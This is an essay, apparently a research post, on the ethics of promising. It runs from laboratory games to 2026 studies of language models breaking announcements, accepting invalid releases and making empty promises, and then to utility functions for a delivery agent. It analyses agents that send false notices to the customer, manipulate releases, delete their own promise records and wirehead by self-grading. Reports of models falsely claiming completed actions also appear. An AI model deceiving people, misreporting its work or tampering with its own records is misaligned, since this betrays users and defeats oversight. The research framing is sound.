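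*Promise keeping and reliance damage* (Sengupta and Vanberg, 2022) suggests that promisors are also more likely to keep their word when the recipient has given up more, and that they do so to spare him regret. In the experiment, a coin flip determined whether the recipient would have received €3 or €7 by stopping the game. He had to choose before the flip, so it couldn't change what he expected from the decider, but she saw the result before she chose. The wish to spare him regret is forward-looking, and it doesn't apply when he will never learn what he missed.

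### From motives to obligations

All these experiments measure what motivates people to keep promises, not whether they are obliged to. In the first Rome experiment, at least 42% of promisors took the money even when they faced their own promisee, but nobody would infer that their promises didn't bind them. A game in which everyone rolled wouldn't show that promises bind, either. An act consequentialist can accept that people care about their past promises, just as she can accept Ross's description of the ordinary man, and a defender of the past-act account can accept that many people keep promises only to avoid disappointing someone.

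Guilt aversion is also a poor candidate for a moral theory, because people usually feel guilty about what they already think is wrong. Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge in a note that guilt may be only a secondary motive, which depends on a belief that disappointing the promisee would be wrong. Vanberg adds that people who keep their word may also do so to avoid guilt, so the two explanations differ over whether the guilt comes from failing to do what the other person thinks *will* happen or from failing to do what *should* happen. Neither explanation establishes whether the guilt is justified.

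Motives do matter to the philosophical accounts that rely on claims about psychology. Hume says that people have a moral feeling, as well as self-interest, as a reason to keep promises. Anonymous players who give up money to keep their word, with no reputation to protect, seem to have such a feeling. Hooker's rule consequentialism depends on which rules people can learn to care about and how hard that is to learn. A rule of keeping promises is easier to teach if people readily learn to dislike breaking their word. Scanlon needs promises to give assurance, and Charness and Dufwenberg's recipients trusted the decider much more often after a promise (79% of the time) than without one (37%). That doesn't show that assurance is possible without a practice of promising, since every player had grown up with one.

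The results from Jena also weaken one attempt to explain away intuitions about secret promises, the suspicion that we condemn Alyssa for not writing her review only because we can't help imagining Brendan's disappointment. This would be quite plausible if people responded only to expectations, but deciders in Jena distinguished between two equally hopeful recipients according to who had made the promise. The one-way game in Rome, however, gives the suspicion some support.

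For a philosopher, though, most of these experiments have a serious flaw in how they classify messages. The assistants who did the sorting usually counted as a promise any statement by the decider that she was going to roll. Owens's argument depends on the difference between saying what one intends and binding oneself to do it, and among the experiments that varied expectations, only the imagined sale deliberately separated the two. The games also gave recipients no way to release a decider from her promise. An experiment that allowed release could have the recipient give up his claim while his hopes stayed the same, and so test whether promisors respond to the hopes or to the claim.

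## Language models tested on keeping and releasing promises

None of the laboratory games let a recipient release the promisor, but an experiment of October 2026 did. The promisor was a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write replies. Companies now also give these models tools for tasks such as booking rooms and sending email. Three other studies that year tested language models on announcements or promises. Such studies can help show whether a model's conduct depends on payoffs, on what others expect, on the last instruction or on the promise. They can't show that a model has any sense of being obliged, because a program that had only learned how promise-keepers write and act would behave in the same way.

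Newer models have replaced most of those tested. The studies used OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, among others. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI released their successors on 17 November. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are older than its Claude Fable 5.2, and the Qwen3 models tested in April are older than the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models tested in October.

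### Announcements assigned to the models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games in which players announce what they will do and then choose in private. In one game, three fishermen share a lake and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The prompt stated how many fish the model had publicly announced it would catch and what the others had announced, and the model then chose its actual catch. Other games involved splitting a restaurant bill or paying into a shared pool. Each game had a single round, so the model had no reputation to protect.

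The study sorts departures from an announcement by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group, assuming everyone else does as announced. The last column shows how often models departed in each way when they had the chance.

| Kind of departure | Model's own payoff | Group's outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Better | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Better | Worse | 38.4% |
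| Altruistic | No better | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No better | No better | 19.3% |

The models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Many of these departures are hard to criticise. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the two other fishermen have announced four each. If everyone does as announced, they catch ten and the lake collapses. By catching one fish instead of two, the model saves the lake for everyone. Ross, who held that weightier considerations can override a promise, would surely recommend this.

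The design paired each possible announcement equally often with each situation. A model that ignored its own announcement would therefore depart from it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, for an average of two thirds. GPT-5-mini matched these figures in almost every game and averaged 66.7%, as expected of a model that considered only payoffs. By contrast, Qwen3-30B always paid its announced amount into the shared pool, although paying nothing would have earned it more. This could reflect respect for the announcement, or the model may simply have repeated a number from its prompt.

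The models' prompt also contained two instructions to maximise their own outcome. A model that broke an announcement for gain was following these instructions, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

It is disputable whether the models had promised anything. The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. They describe the announcements as costless and non-binding, although they didn't state this in the prompt. Saying that one will catch two fish is at most a statement of intention, and the models hadn't even said it. On the past-act account, the models made no promise because they had not used any power to bind themselves. Scanlon's Principle F doesn't apply either, because they had not led anyone to expect anything. Each model chose alone, in response to a description of what others had announced, so there were no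 other players to form expectations. Each was in much the same position as the driver who clearly remembers promising a lift but never promised it.

The study also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate 20,428 of the models' explanations of broken announcements for signs of awareness. About half never mentioned the announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model's silence about its announcement is weak evidence that the announcement played no part in its choice. The explanations also don't always fit the choices. In one, the model argues for keeping to an announcement of no fish, although the recorded catch was five. Among the models that did discuss the announcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5, having supposedly announced no fish, caught five and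 pointed out that nothing in the rules enforced announcements.

### Announcements the models wrote

In a July follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents, each a separate copy of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action in private. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted the others.

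These announcements are closer to promises. An agent that says it will order the cheap dish, and urges the others to do the same, deliberately gives them an expectation, which may be enough for Scanlon. Owens would call the announcement only a statement of intention.

When every player in a group was the same model, no model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements when splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6%, depending on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 61.9% in a game where someone has to volunteer for a task that reduces their own reward, but none in the effort game. That result isn't evidence that it respected its word, because everyone in the effort game earns the most by announcing the highest effort and then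 making that effort.

The restaurant game shows that a count of broken announcements doesn't separate harmful breaches from harmless ones. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to a diner and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 to her share of the bill. Yet if everyone orders the expensive dish, each ends up with 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 5 − 2 = 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Llama's agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which earned them 3 and harmed nobody.

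Claude's agents broke all their restaurant announcements in the first round and about a fifth in later rounds. But they still earned 2 each, so they must have kept ordering the expensive dish and started announcing it honestly. They changed their announcements to match their conduct, whereas a promisor is supposed to change their conduct to match the promise. In the shared-pool game, the agents' conduct did change. They contributed nothing in the first round, but their earnings imply that by the last round each was contributing about two of its five tokens. By then they broke only 8% of their announcements.

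In the cases where agents broke their announcements most often, they had described the breach beforehand in their private plans more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues call this self-reported premeditation because the plan is only text that the model produced. The prompt probably encouraged it, since it asked separately for the agent's plan and its public statement, and again told the agent to maximise its own outcome.

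The July study also put different models in the same group. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 to their 2.37. The proposed explanation is that Llama treats announcements as binding and the other models do not. This fits the GPT groups, where the majority's deception rate was 79%, but it fits the Claude groups poorly, since the rate there was only 14%. To earn only 0.02 per round, the Llama agent must have ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds while the Claude agents ordered the expensive one. Misplaced trust in their announcements can explain only a small share of those rounds.

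### Who can cancel a promise to Alice

The October experiment concerned a more ordinary kind of promise, one made to a particular person at her request. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) imagine an assistant that serves a team in a company chat. Alice asks it to book the Maple room for Friday once the agenda is final, and it says it will. Later a colleague tells it not to book the room.

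The study takes its definition of a commitment from research on multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that deals with programs that interact with one another. Following a 1999 paper by Munindar Singh, it writes a commitment as

*c* = ⟨*A*, *y*, *φ*, *α*⟩,

where *A* owes *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds. Here *A* is the assistant, *y* is Alice, *φ* is that the agenda is final, and *α* is booking the room. Computer scientists call *y* the creditor, and philosophers would call her the promisee. Since the decision is now hers, only Alice can release the assistant, unless she has named someone to decide for her or the company's policy gives someone else that power. Her manager can't do it simply by outranking her.

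The researchers scripted the chats and worded the assistant's promise the same way no matter who cancelled. The cancellation could come from Alice, from a colleague she had named to decide, from another colleague, from her manager or from an automated bot. Some speakers cancelled directly, while others only hinted, reported that Alice had cancelled, or claimed that the task was impossible. In one variation, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. There were 15 variations, including one where nobody cancelled. The researchers ran each with and without a stated rule about who may cancel, after a short or a long delay, for eight tasks with three wordings each, which gives 1,440 episodes (15 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3). They used two of the tasks to tune the prompts and reported results for the other six.

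An assistant can make two opposite errors. It can drop a promise on the word of someone who has no power to release it, or perform the promised act after a valid release. It could avoid the first error by never dropping a promise, or the second by always dropping it, so a fair test has to measure both. The table gives the error rates in percent, without and with the rule.

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Drops it without asking after an invalid release | Performs after a valid release |
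|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 / 6 | 18 / 13 | 67 / 62 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 / 6 | 19 / 5 | 53 / 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 / 67 | 61 / 56 | 32 / 25 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 / 28 | 58 / 24 | 21 / 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 / 25 | 64 / 21 | 4 / 8 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 / 17 | 28 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The figures for invalid releases include the manager's cancellations only where the prompt stated the rule, because otherwise it is unclear whether a manager may cancel. Llama drops promises as often in the first column, where nobody has cancelled them, as in the second, so it seems mostly to forget them. All of gpt-6.1-sol's failures in the first column come from one task, posting an announcement, whose request left out the text to post.

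Without the rule, the larger models tended to obey the last direct instruction. When an ordinary colleague told them to drop Alice's request, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of cases and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. If the colleague only hinted that the task was unnecessary, gpt-6.1-sol asked Alice in 92% of cases. Who was speaking also made some difference, and across all six models, having the power to release the promise affected the outcome more than outranking Alice did. But when Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models went ahead in at least 67% of cases.

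Philosophically, only one of the two errors breaks a promise. The assistant breaks its promise to Alice if it drops the task because a colleague said so. Booking the room after Alice has released the assistant doesn't break the promise, since a released promisor is usually free to do the act anyway, but it is still a mistake because she has said that she doesn't want it.

### Records and rules

The smaller models usually acknowledged Alice's cancellation when it arrived. But when the agenda became final a few messages later, they booked the room anyway, apparently having lost track of the cancellation. The larger models kept track of it but accepted cancellations from the wrong people. Wei and colleagues tested this diagnosis by giving the models different pieces of information.

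One sentence stating that a promise belongs to the person who received it reduced the first error in the larger models, from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for gpt-6.1-sol. It barely changed how often the smaller models made the second error, performing after a valid release. The researchers then added a note to every message stating what the assistant had promised and to whom. This reduced the first error further but made the second more frequent in three models. Gemma's rate of the second error rose from 53% to 74%, presumably because the note still listed the promise to Alice as open after she had cancelled it. When the note also recorded her release, Gemma's rate fell to 32% and gpt-6-luna's fell from 37% to 3%.

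These notes were always correct because the researchers supplied them. In practice, an assistant would have to keep its own promise record, showing what it promised, to whom, and whether it has kept the promise or been released. The researchers gave five of the models tools for keeping this record, wrote the first entry for them and showed them the record after every message. The rate at which models still did what they had promised after a valid release then fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to 0% for gpt-6-luna. Llama's rate fell only from 32% to 24%, although it nearly always recorded the release.

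The record helped because the assistant no longer had to work out the promise's status from a long conversation, but it didn't specify whose cancellation counted. Without the rule, the models recorded 42% to 85% of invalid cancellations as releases and then acted on these entries. The rate at which Gemma dropped promises after an invalid release rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting those it would have dropped anyway. With both the record and the rule, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the rule alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points.

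Letting a model reason at length before acting had much the same effect as the record. After a valid release, Gemma still did what it had promised 9% of the time, down from 53%, but without the rule it also dropped more promises after invalid releases.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model was responding to the promise, because the assistant promised in every episode. An assistant that simply did what Alice currently wanted would drop the task when she cancelled it and check with her when anyone else cancelled it. The stated rule is also that *requests* belong to the people who make them, with no mention of promises. To isolate the promise, an experimenter could have Alice make the same request in two episodes, with the assistant promising to do the task in one and saying only that it would probably do it in the other. If a more important task then came up, an assistant that gave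 weight to its promises would more often ask Alice to release it in the episode where it had promised.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Alice's assistant had the tools to book the room, but many chatbots promise things they have no means of doing. For example, a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't keep a promise to remind him tomorrow to pay the rent. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the program's tools or the way it runs could carry it out. The paper uses the same definition of a commitment, but adds a time limit and a condition for release.

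Models received 293 requests for later action, such as sending a reminder, calling back or remembering an allergy for next time. In the simplest of five set-ups, the model had no tools and no information in its prompt about when it would run. In the other four, it had basic tools such as a calculator, and in three of these it also had a scheduler, a lasting memory or a way to pass requests to human staff.

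In the simplest set-up, four small models with publicly available weights failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, because it usually said that it couldn't help later. It also judged all the replies, including its own. Compared with human labels, it counted too many failures, but even on the most cautious reading the small models failed in 31.5% of replies. The test requests invited such promises. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, when few users asked for later action, the estimated rate was only about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies.

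How often the models promised depended heavily on the request. They made a promise in 80.2% of replies to requests to remember something, but in only 18.4% of replies to requests for a reminder, although they could do neither. Even when they had a scheduler, they did not call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. Tang and colleagues excluded replies that mainly asked the user for details from this figure.

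Telling the models when they could run reduced the failure rate in the simplest set-up to 25.0%, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. Detailed instructions about what they could do worked better, though the models then refused more requests for reminders they could have set. Having the models rewrite any reply the checker flagged removed slightly more failures in the simplest set-up and led to fewer needless refusals. But a rewrite only withdraws the promise, so the user still has no reminder.

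The accounts of promising differ on what is wrong with an empty promise. Act consequentialists would look at what the user does because of it. If he sets no alarm and pays his rent late, making the promise caused the harm, and the program can't later choose whether to keep it. On Rawls's practice account, inability might normally excuse a promisor, but hardly one whose inability was knowable from the start. The chatbot's operator also gains a satisfied customer from a practice whose rule the program can't follow.

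On Scanlon's account, sending the reply is already wrong, because it breaks Principle D, which requires due care about the expectations we create. Principle L might then call for a warning, but the program can't give one unless the user writes again.

The past-act account has more difficulty with a promise the program cannot keep. Tang and colleagues follow the philosopher John Searle, for whom a promise presupposes that the speaker can perform the act, so a promise made without that ability is defective from the start. One possible view is that the defective promise gives the user no right to a reminder, just as nobody can sell a house he doesn't own. Another is that the user does acquire the right and the program will inevitably violate it. The second view better explains why he could complain that he never got his reminder, but it requires an obligation to do the impossible. A defender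 of the first view can say that his complaint is about the false assurance, which he can make without having any right to the reminder.

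## A delivery agent's promise written as a utility function

A simple program can choose by consulting a written utility function, though language models do not, and writing such a function shows what each account of promising would have the program do. Suppose an agent plans trips for one delivery van and always picks the option with the highest expected score. It has promised Ana a parcel at noon. At eleven, another customer offers it a job that would make the noon delivery impossible. Leaving the promise aside, delivering to Ana is worth 10 and the other job is worth 12, so an agent that gives promises no weight takes the other job. The accounts of promising disagree about how much, if anything, the agent should subtract from the 12.

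### Subtracting for disappointment

On a purely forward-looking expectation account, what matters is how firmly Ana expects the parcel when it fails to come. Let *c* be her confidence at noon, from 0 to 1. The rival job then scores

12 − 5*c*,

which has the same form as the guilt-aversion models from the laboratory games. If *c* is 0.9, the rival job scores 7.5 and the agent delivers. It would take the rival job only if her confidence were below 0.4.

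But the agent can change her confidence. Suppose that, at a cost of 0.5, it can send Ana a false notice that a burst pipe has ruined her parcel, which cuts *c* to 0.1. The rival job now scores 12 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 11, so the agent lies to her and takes it. It would do so even if she might see through the lie. Let *r* be the chance that she believes the notice, and suppose that otherwise her confidence stays at 0.9. The expected score is

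11.5 − 5(0.1*r* + 0.9(1 − *r*)) = 7 + 4*r*,

which is more than 10 whenever *r* is above 3/4.

An honest warning that the agent is taking another job might lower Ana's confidence just as far. If sending it takes nothing off the agent's score, it scores 11.5, and the agent prefers it to the lie only because the lie takes more off the score. If the warning led Ana to complain, and the complaint took 1 off the score, the agent would go back to lying. Engineers could add a penalty for lies. The agent would then warn her honestly but still leave her without the parcel, even though a promisor owes the act and not just a warning.

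If Ana tells the agent not to come, *c* falls to 0 and the rival job scores 12. That is the right result, but the release produces it in the same way as the false notice, by lowering her confidence. The function also gives the wrong result when a release doesn't change her confidence. Suppose she says the agent may take a better job if one turns up, but she doubts that one will, so *c* stays at 0.9. The rival job still scores 7.5, and the agent turns it down to keep a promise she has cancelled.

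Engineers could fix *c* at its value when the agent made the promise. The false notice would then be useless, since the rival job would score 12 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 7. This change is closer to Scanlon's view that a promisor must answer for the expectation she created. But Ana's confidence at nine o'clock is a past fact by noon, so the repaired function is a history utility, and it needs a separate term for release.

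### Subtracting for lost trust

Hume's farmer keeps his word because breaking it would lose him his neighbours' trust. To copy him, the agent could subtract 6 from its score if people discover the breach. If the chance of discovery is *q*, the rival job's expected score is 12 − 6*q*, and the agent breaks its promise whenever *q* is below 1/3.

Suppose *q* is 1/2, so that the rival job scores 9 and the agent delivers. If the story about the burst pipe cuts the chance of discovery to 1/10, the rival job scores 12 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 10.9. An honest warning makes discovery certain and scores 6, so this agent strongly prefers lying. The function probably overstates the loss from a warning, since people lose less trust in someone who warns them. But the agent would prefer the warning to the lie only if that loss were less than 1.1.

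Rawls's fairness version avoids this problem because someone who takes advantage of a practice does so whether or not anyone notices. Its utility function would subtract a fixed amount whenever the agent used the practice of promising and then broke its rule. The past-act account leads to a function of the same form.

### Subtracting for the broken promise

On the past-act account, the agent subtracts 5 if it promised to deliver, does not deliver, and Ana has not released it. The rival job scores 7, regardless of what Ana believes or anyone finds out. Sending the false notice lowers the score by 0.5 and gains nothing. The promise is still pro tanto, since a rival job worth more than 15 would override it. The table gives the rival job's score under each function, while delivering always scores 10. The chance of discovery is 1/2 unless the agent lies to Ana or warns her.

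| Situation | Disappointment | Lost trust | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana expects the parcel | 7.5 | 9 | 7 |
| The agent first sends the false notice | 11 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| The agent first warns her honestly | 11.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Ana tells it not to come | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ana releases it but still expects the parcel | 7.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Ana wrongly believes that it promised | 7.5 | 9 | 12 |

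The past-act function also has a weakness. A release raises the agent's best score from 10 to 12, so the agent has a reason to get one by any means that lowers its score by less than 2. It could falsely tell Ana that her parcel is ruined, wait for her to say "never mind, then", and take the rival job for a score of 11.5. Researchers who want AI systems to let people switch them off face the same difficulty, because a system whose score depends on whether someone presses the switch has a reason to manipulate that person. The natural remedy is to count only releases that Ana gives freely and without being deceived, just as fraud can void a promise. The trick then scores 6.5, but the function now depends on how Ana came to give the release as well as on whether she gave it.

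### Two mornings with the same ending

Suppose the agent promised Ana the parcel one morning, while on another it promised nothing but she expected the parcel because she misunderstood a message meant for her neighbour. Nobody kept a record on either morning. If the agent takes the rival job both times, the van, the parcel and Ana's disappointment are the same at noon, but the past-act function gives 7 for the first morning and 12 for the second. As in the driver's case, no state utility over these physical facts can produce that difference.

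Computer scientists know this limit from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the current state and the latest action, not on how the program got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid. No reward based on position makes the four policies of always going left, right, up or down better than all the others.

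Promise-keeping resembles this task because it requires a later act to match an earlier one. Suppose the agent can promise either noon or one o'clock and then deliver at either time, and the state doesn't show which time it promised. Let promising noon earn *a*, promising one o'clock earn *b*, delivering at noon earn *x* and delivering at one earn *y*. Keeping the promise then earns *a* + *x* or *b* + *y*, while breaking it earns *a* + *y* or *b* + *x*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *x* + *y*, so no choice of rewards can make both kept promises better than both broken ones.

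Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Engineers could score the rival job at 7 if the agent promised every customer, or leave it at 12 if the agent never promised, but an agent that promises only some customers needs both numbers for the same state.

Using several rewards at once avoids part of the problem. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a set of rewards can pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies. With the two delivery times, two rewards are enough. One gives 1 for promising noon and −1 for delivering at noon, and the other reverses the signs. A kept promise totals 0 on both, while a broken one totals −1 on one of them, so the rule "at least 0 on both" accepts exactly the kept promises. However, an agent that follows this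 rule is satisfying two requirements rather than maximising a utility.

Engineers can also use a simpler solution, which is to add more information to the state. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, the limits that Abel and colleagues proved hold for rewards that are Markov on the states the designer started with.

### Adding a promise record

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) noted that states can include enough history to determine any reward of this kind, but that designing such states by hand is often difficult. They showed how to build them automatically from rewards written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), they built the states by adding variables that track whether such statements are true. One of their examples is a reward for delivering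 an item within five stages of an order.

Their logic has an operator that means "since", which fits promises well. Ana's promise is *open* if, since making it, the agent has neither delivered the parcel nor received a release. The agent can check this at each stage without searching the morning's messages, because the promise is open if the agent has just made it, or if it was open one stage earlier and neither a delivery nor a release has happened since.

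One stored entry is therefore enough to make a function that depends only on the present state agree with the past-act function on both mornings. Let *o* be 1 if the entry records an open promise at noon and 0 otherwise, and let the agent subtract 5*o* from its score. On the morning with a promise, delivering closes the promise and scores 10, while taking the rival job leaves it open and scores 12 − 5 = 7. On the morning without a promise, *o* is 0 and the rival job scores 12. The functions agree because the two mornings no longer end in the same state.

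The entry also improves the agent's choices. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee only when someone asks for it. Without a variable for unserved orders, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it. The delivery agent would have a similar problem if it promised on half of all mornings and could not tell which. It would always deliver, because that scores 10, while always taking the rival job averages (7 + 12)/2 = 9.5. With the entry, it delivers only when it has promised and averages (10 + 12)/2 = 11.

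Engineers now often write this kind of memory as a *reward machine*, a small set of states with a reward attached to each move between them. *RM-VLM* (2026) states that rewards that depend on history become Markov once the state includes the machine's state as well as the environment's. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent earns a reward for visiting a coffee machine and then an office. The reward machine's state records whether the agent has already been to the coffee machine, which its position on the grid doesn't show.

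A machine for Ana's promise could have the states "no promise", "open", "kept", "released" and "broken". If the promise is still open at noon, the machine moves to "broken" and the agent loses 5. "Broken" needs to be separate from "no promise". If the machine went back to "no promise" after noon, the breach would stop counting, as it does under the time-relative values discussed earlier, and the agent would have no reason to apologise or bring the parcel late.

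*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general test for how much memory each account needs when planning over a fixed number of periods. We can treat two histories as one if they have the same current physical state, give every possible continuation the same value, and remain equivalent after any common next step. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions, merging histories this way leaves the smallest memory that still lets the agent plan step by step.

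The past-act function gives the same result for a promise made by phone at nine as for one made by text at ten, and the same result for a released promise as for no promise. Before noon, the agent therefore needs only one yes-or-no entry per promise, recording whether it is still open. With the function that subtracts for Ana's disappointment at noon, the agent needs no record, because her confidence is part of the present state. The repaired version uses her confidence at the time of the promise, so the agent has to store that number.

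Even a small memory has to be updated correctly. An ordinary reward machine depends on a labelling function, which identifies the events that move it from one state to another. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that without a suitable labelling function, such a machine can't represent even some tasks that depend only on the current state. The paper proposes machines that don't need an explicit labelling function. For Ana's promise, something must still judge whether "don't worry about the parcel" is a release, whether Ana said it and whether anyone misled her. Language models with promise records often failed at this step by recording a colleague's cancellation as a release.

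The updates also have to continue after the agent is deployed. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) raises a similar issue for agents whose best action depends on how much reward they have already received. These agents keep a running total in the state, so they need to keep receiving rewards after training. The delivery agent likewise needs continuing news of releases. If Ana's message is lost, it will drive to her door unnecessarily.

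### Altering the record

If the function depends on the stored entry, the agent can gain by changing that entry. Suppose deleting it lowers the agent's score by 0.5. The rival job then scores 11.5, and Ana is still waiting for her parcel. As with the false notice, the agent has changed what the function measures without keeping the promise. Breaking the promise scores higher than keeping it whenever the deletion lowers the score by less than 2.

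Extra copies would help. Suppose the agent loses 5 if *any* copy shows an open promise, and loses 0.5 for each copy it alters. With four copies, altering them all loses it 2, which leaves it no better off than delivering. If the rival job were worth 14, it would take eight copies to remove the advantage of altering them, so the more the rival job is worth, the more copies are needed.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general result about this kind of manipulation for an agent whose reward, between 0 and 1, depends on what it observes and not on what is really the case. If honest work earns at most some amount *r* below 1 on average, and a manipulation that earns 1 is always available, the agent's best policy is always to manipulate. An agent that works honestly on the first step loses at least 1 − *r* on average, and it can't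 make up the loss later because manipulating at every step already earns the maximum.

They also trained two small language models on three tasks and had the models grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's grades for its one-sentence summaries rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external score as the reward, accuracy reached about 0.20. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades affected the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the incentive explains only part of the inflation. Choosing a high grade is much easier than breaking into a log, so the experiment doesn't show that a delivery agent would discover how to delete its promises. But an agent that can mark its own promises as released without any check is in much the same position as a model that grades its own summaries.

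In a better design, the agent would judge a plan by what it now believes about the past. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses rewards that depend on an agent's beliefs in this way. At eleven, the agent believes that it promised Ana the parcel and that she hasn't released it. Deleting the log wouldn't change that, so the agent expects the plan to score 12 − 0.5 − 5 = 6.5.

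The agent might instead try to change its own beliefs. To prevent this, the paper proposes having the agent evaluate future events with its *current* model of the world, so it gains nothing by corrupting the model. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has observed enough to know what happened. It also can't protect the agent from honest mistakes. If the agent falsely believes that it promised, it scores the rival job at 7, like the driver who clearly remembers a promise she never made.

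### Preferences about the future and about what happened

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from other kinds of preference. An agent that has only preferences over future states compares plans by how the world will be after they end, especially long afterwards. An agent with other preferences can also care about what happens along the way. Byrnes contrasts "humans will eventually wind up in control" with "humans will remain in control". A plan that takes power away from people and later gives it back satisfies only the first. Similarly, if the delivery agent brings Ana's parcel at six, she ends up with it, but the agent has broken its promise. Byrnes thinks an agent can have both kinds of preference at once, as people do.

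One critic replied that states contain records. If a logbook lists every event as it happens, a preference about how things happen can become a preference about what the logbook will contain at the end. The critic added that the world is full of records, and that nobody could secretly alter them all consistently. Byrnes answered with two extreme cases. If the agent can alter the logbook, it will, and it then behaves like any other agent that pursues a future state. If nobody can alter it, it is more helpful to say that the agent has preferences about history, and that the logbook is a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences.

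Byrnes's answer seems right, as the delivery agent's function shows. The *o* in it could mean two things. If it means that the stored entry reads "open", the function is a real state utility, and the agent gains by deleting the entry. If it means that the promise really is open, the agent gains nothing by deleting the entry, but the function then depends on what the agent and Ana did that morning, so it is really a history utility. If a false entry appears on the morning without a promise, the first function scores the rival job at 7 and the second scores it at 12.

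If engineers avoid the choice by allowing any past fact into the state, then saying that an agent maximises a state utility rules out no behaviour. Suppose an agent keeps its promises only on Tuesdays. If the state includes the whole history, the agent maximises a utility that gives 1 to every history in which it behaves this way and 0 to all others. We could choose scores in the same way for an agent that never keeps a promise. Knowing that an agent maximises some state utility therefore wouldn't help Ana predict whether her parcel will come.

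Byrnes mentions a version of this point from physics. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of every particle at midnight determines everything that led up to it, so a ranking of final states is also a ranking of histories. The two mornings could then never end in exactly the same state. Byrnes treats this as a technicality because a function of particle positions that picked out honest statements would be hopelessly complicated. The same is presumably true of a function that picked out kept promises.

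Another critic pointed out that anyone who proposes such preferences should write down the utility function, not just say that a suitable one exists, because it may be much more complex than it sounds. The past-act function is fairly simple, since it needs only one entry for each promise and a short rule for updating that entry, although the rule doesn't specify what counts as a valid release.

### Rewarding kept promises or penalising broken ones

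The agent could add 5 for a kept promise instead of subtracting 5 for a broken one. Once it has promised Ana the parcel, it makes the same choice either way, because delivering beats the rival job by 15 to 12 with the bonus and by 10 to 7 with the penalty. The two designs differ in whether the agent should promise at all and in how it should respond to a possible release from its promise.

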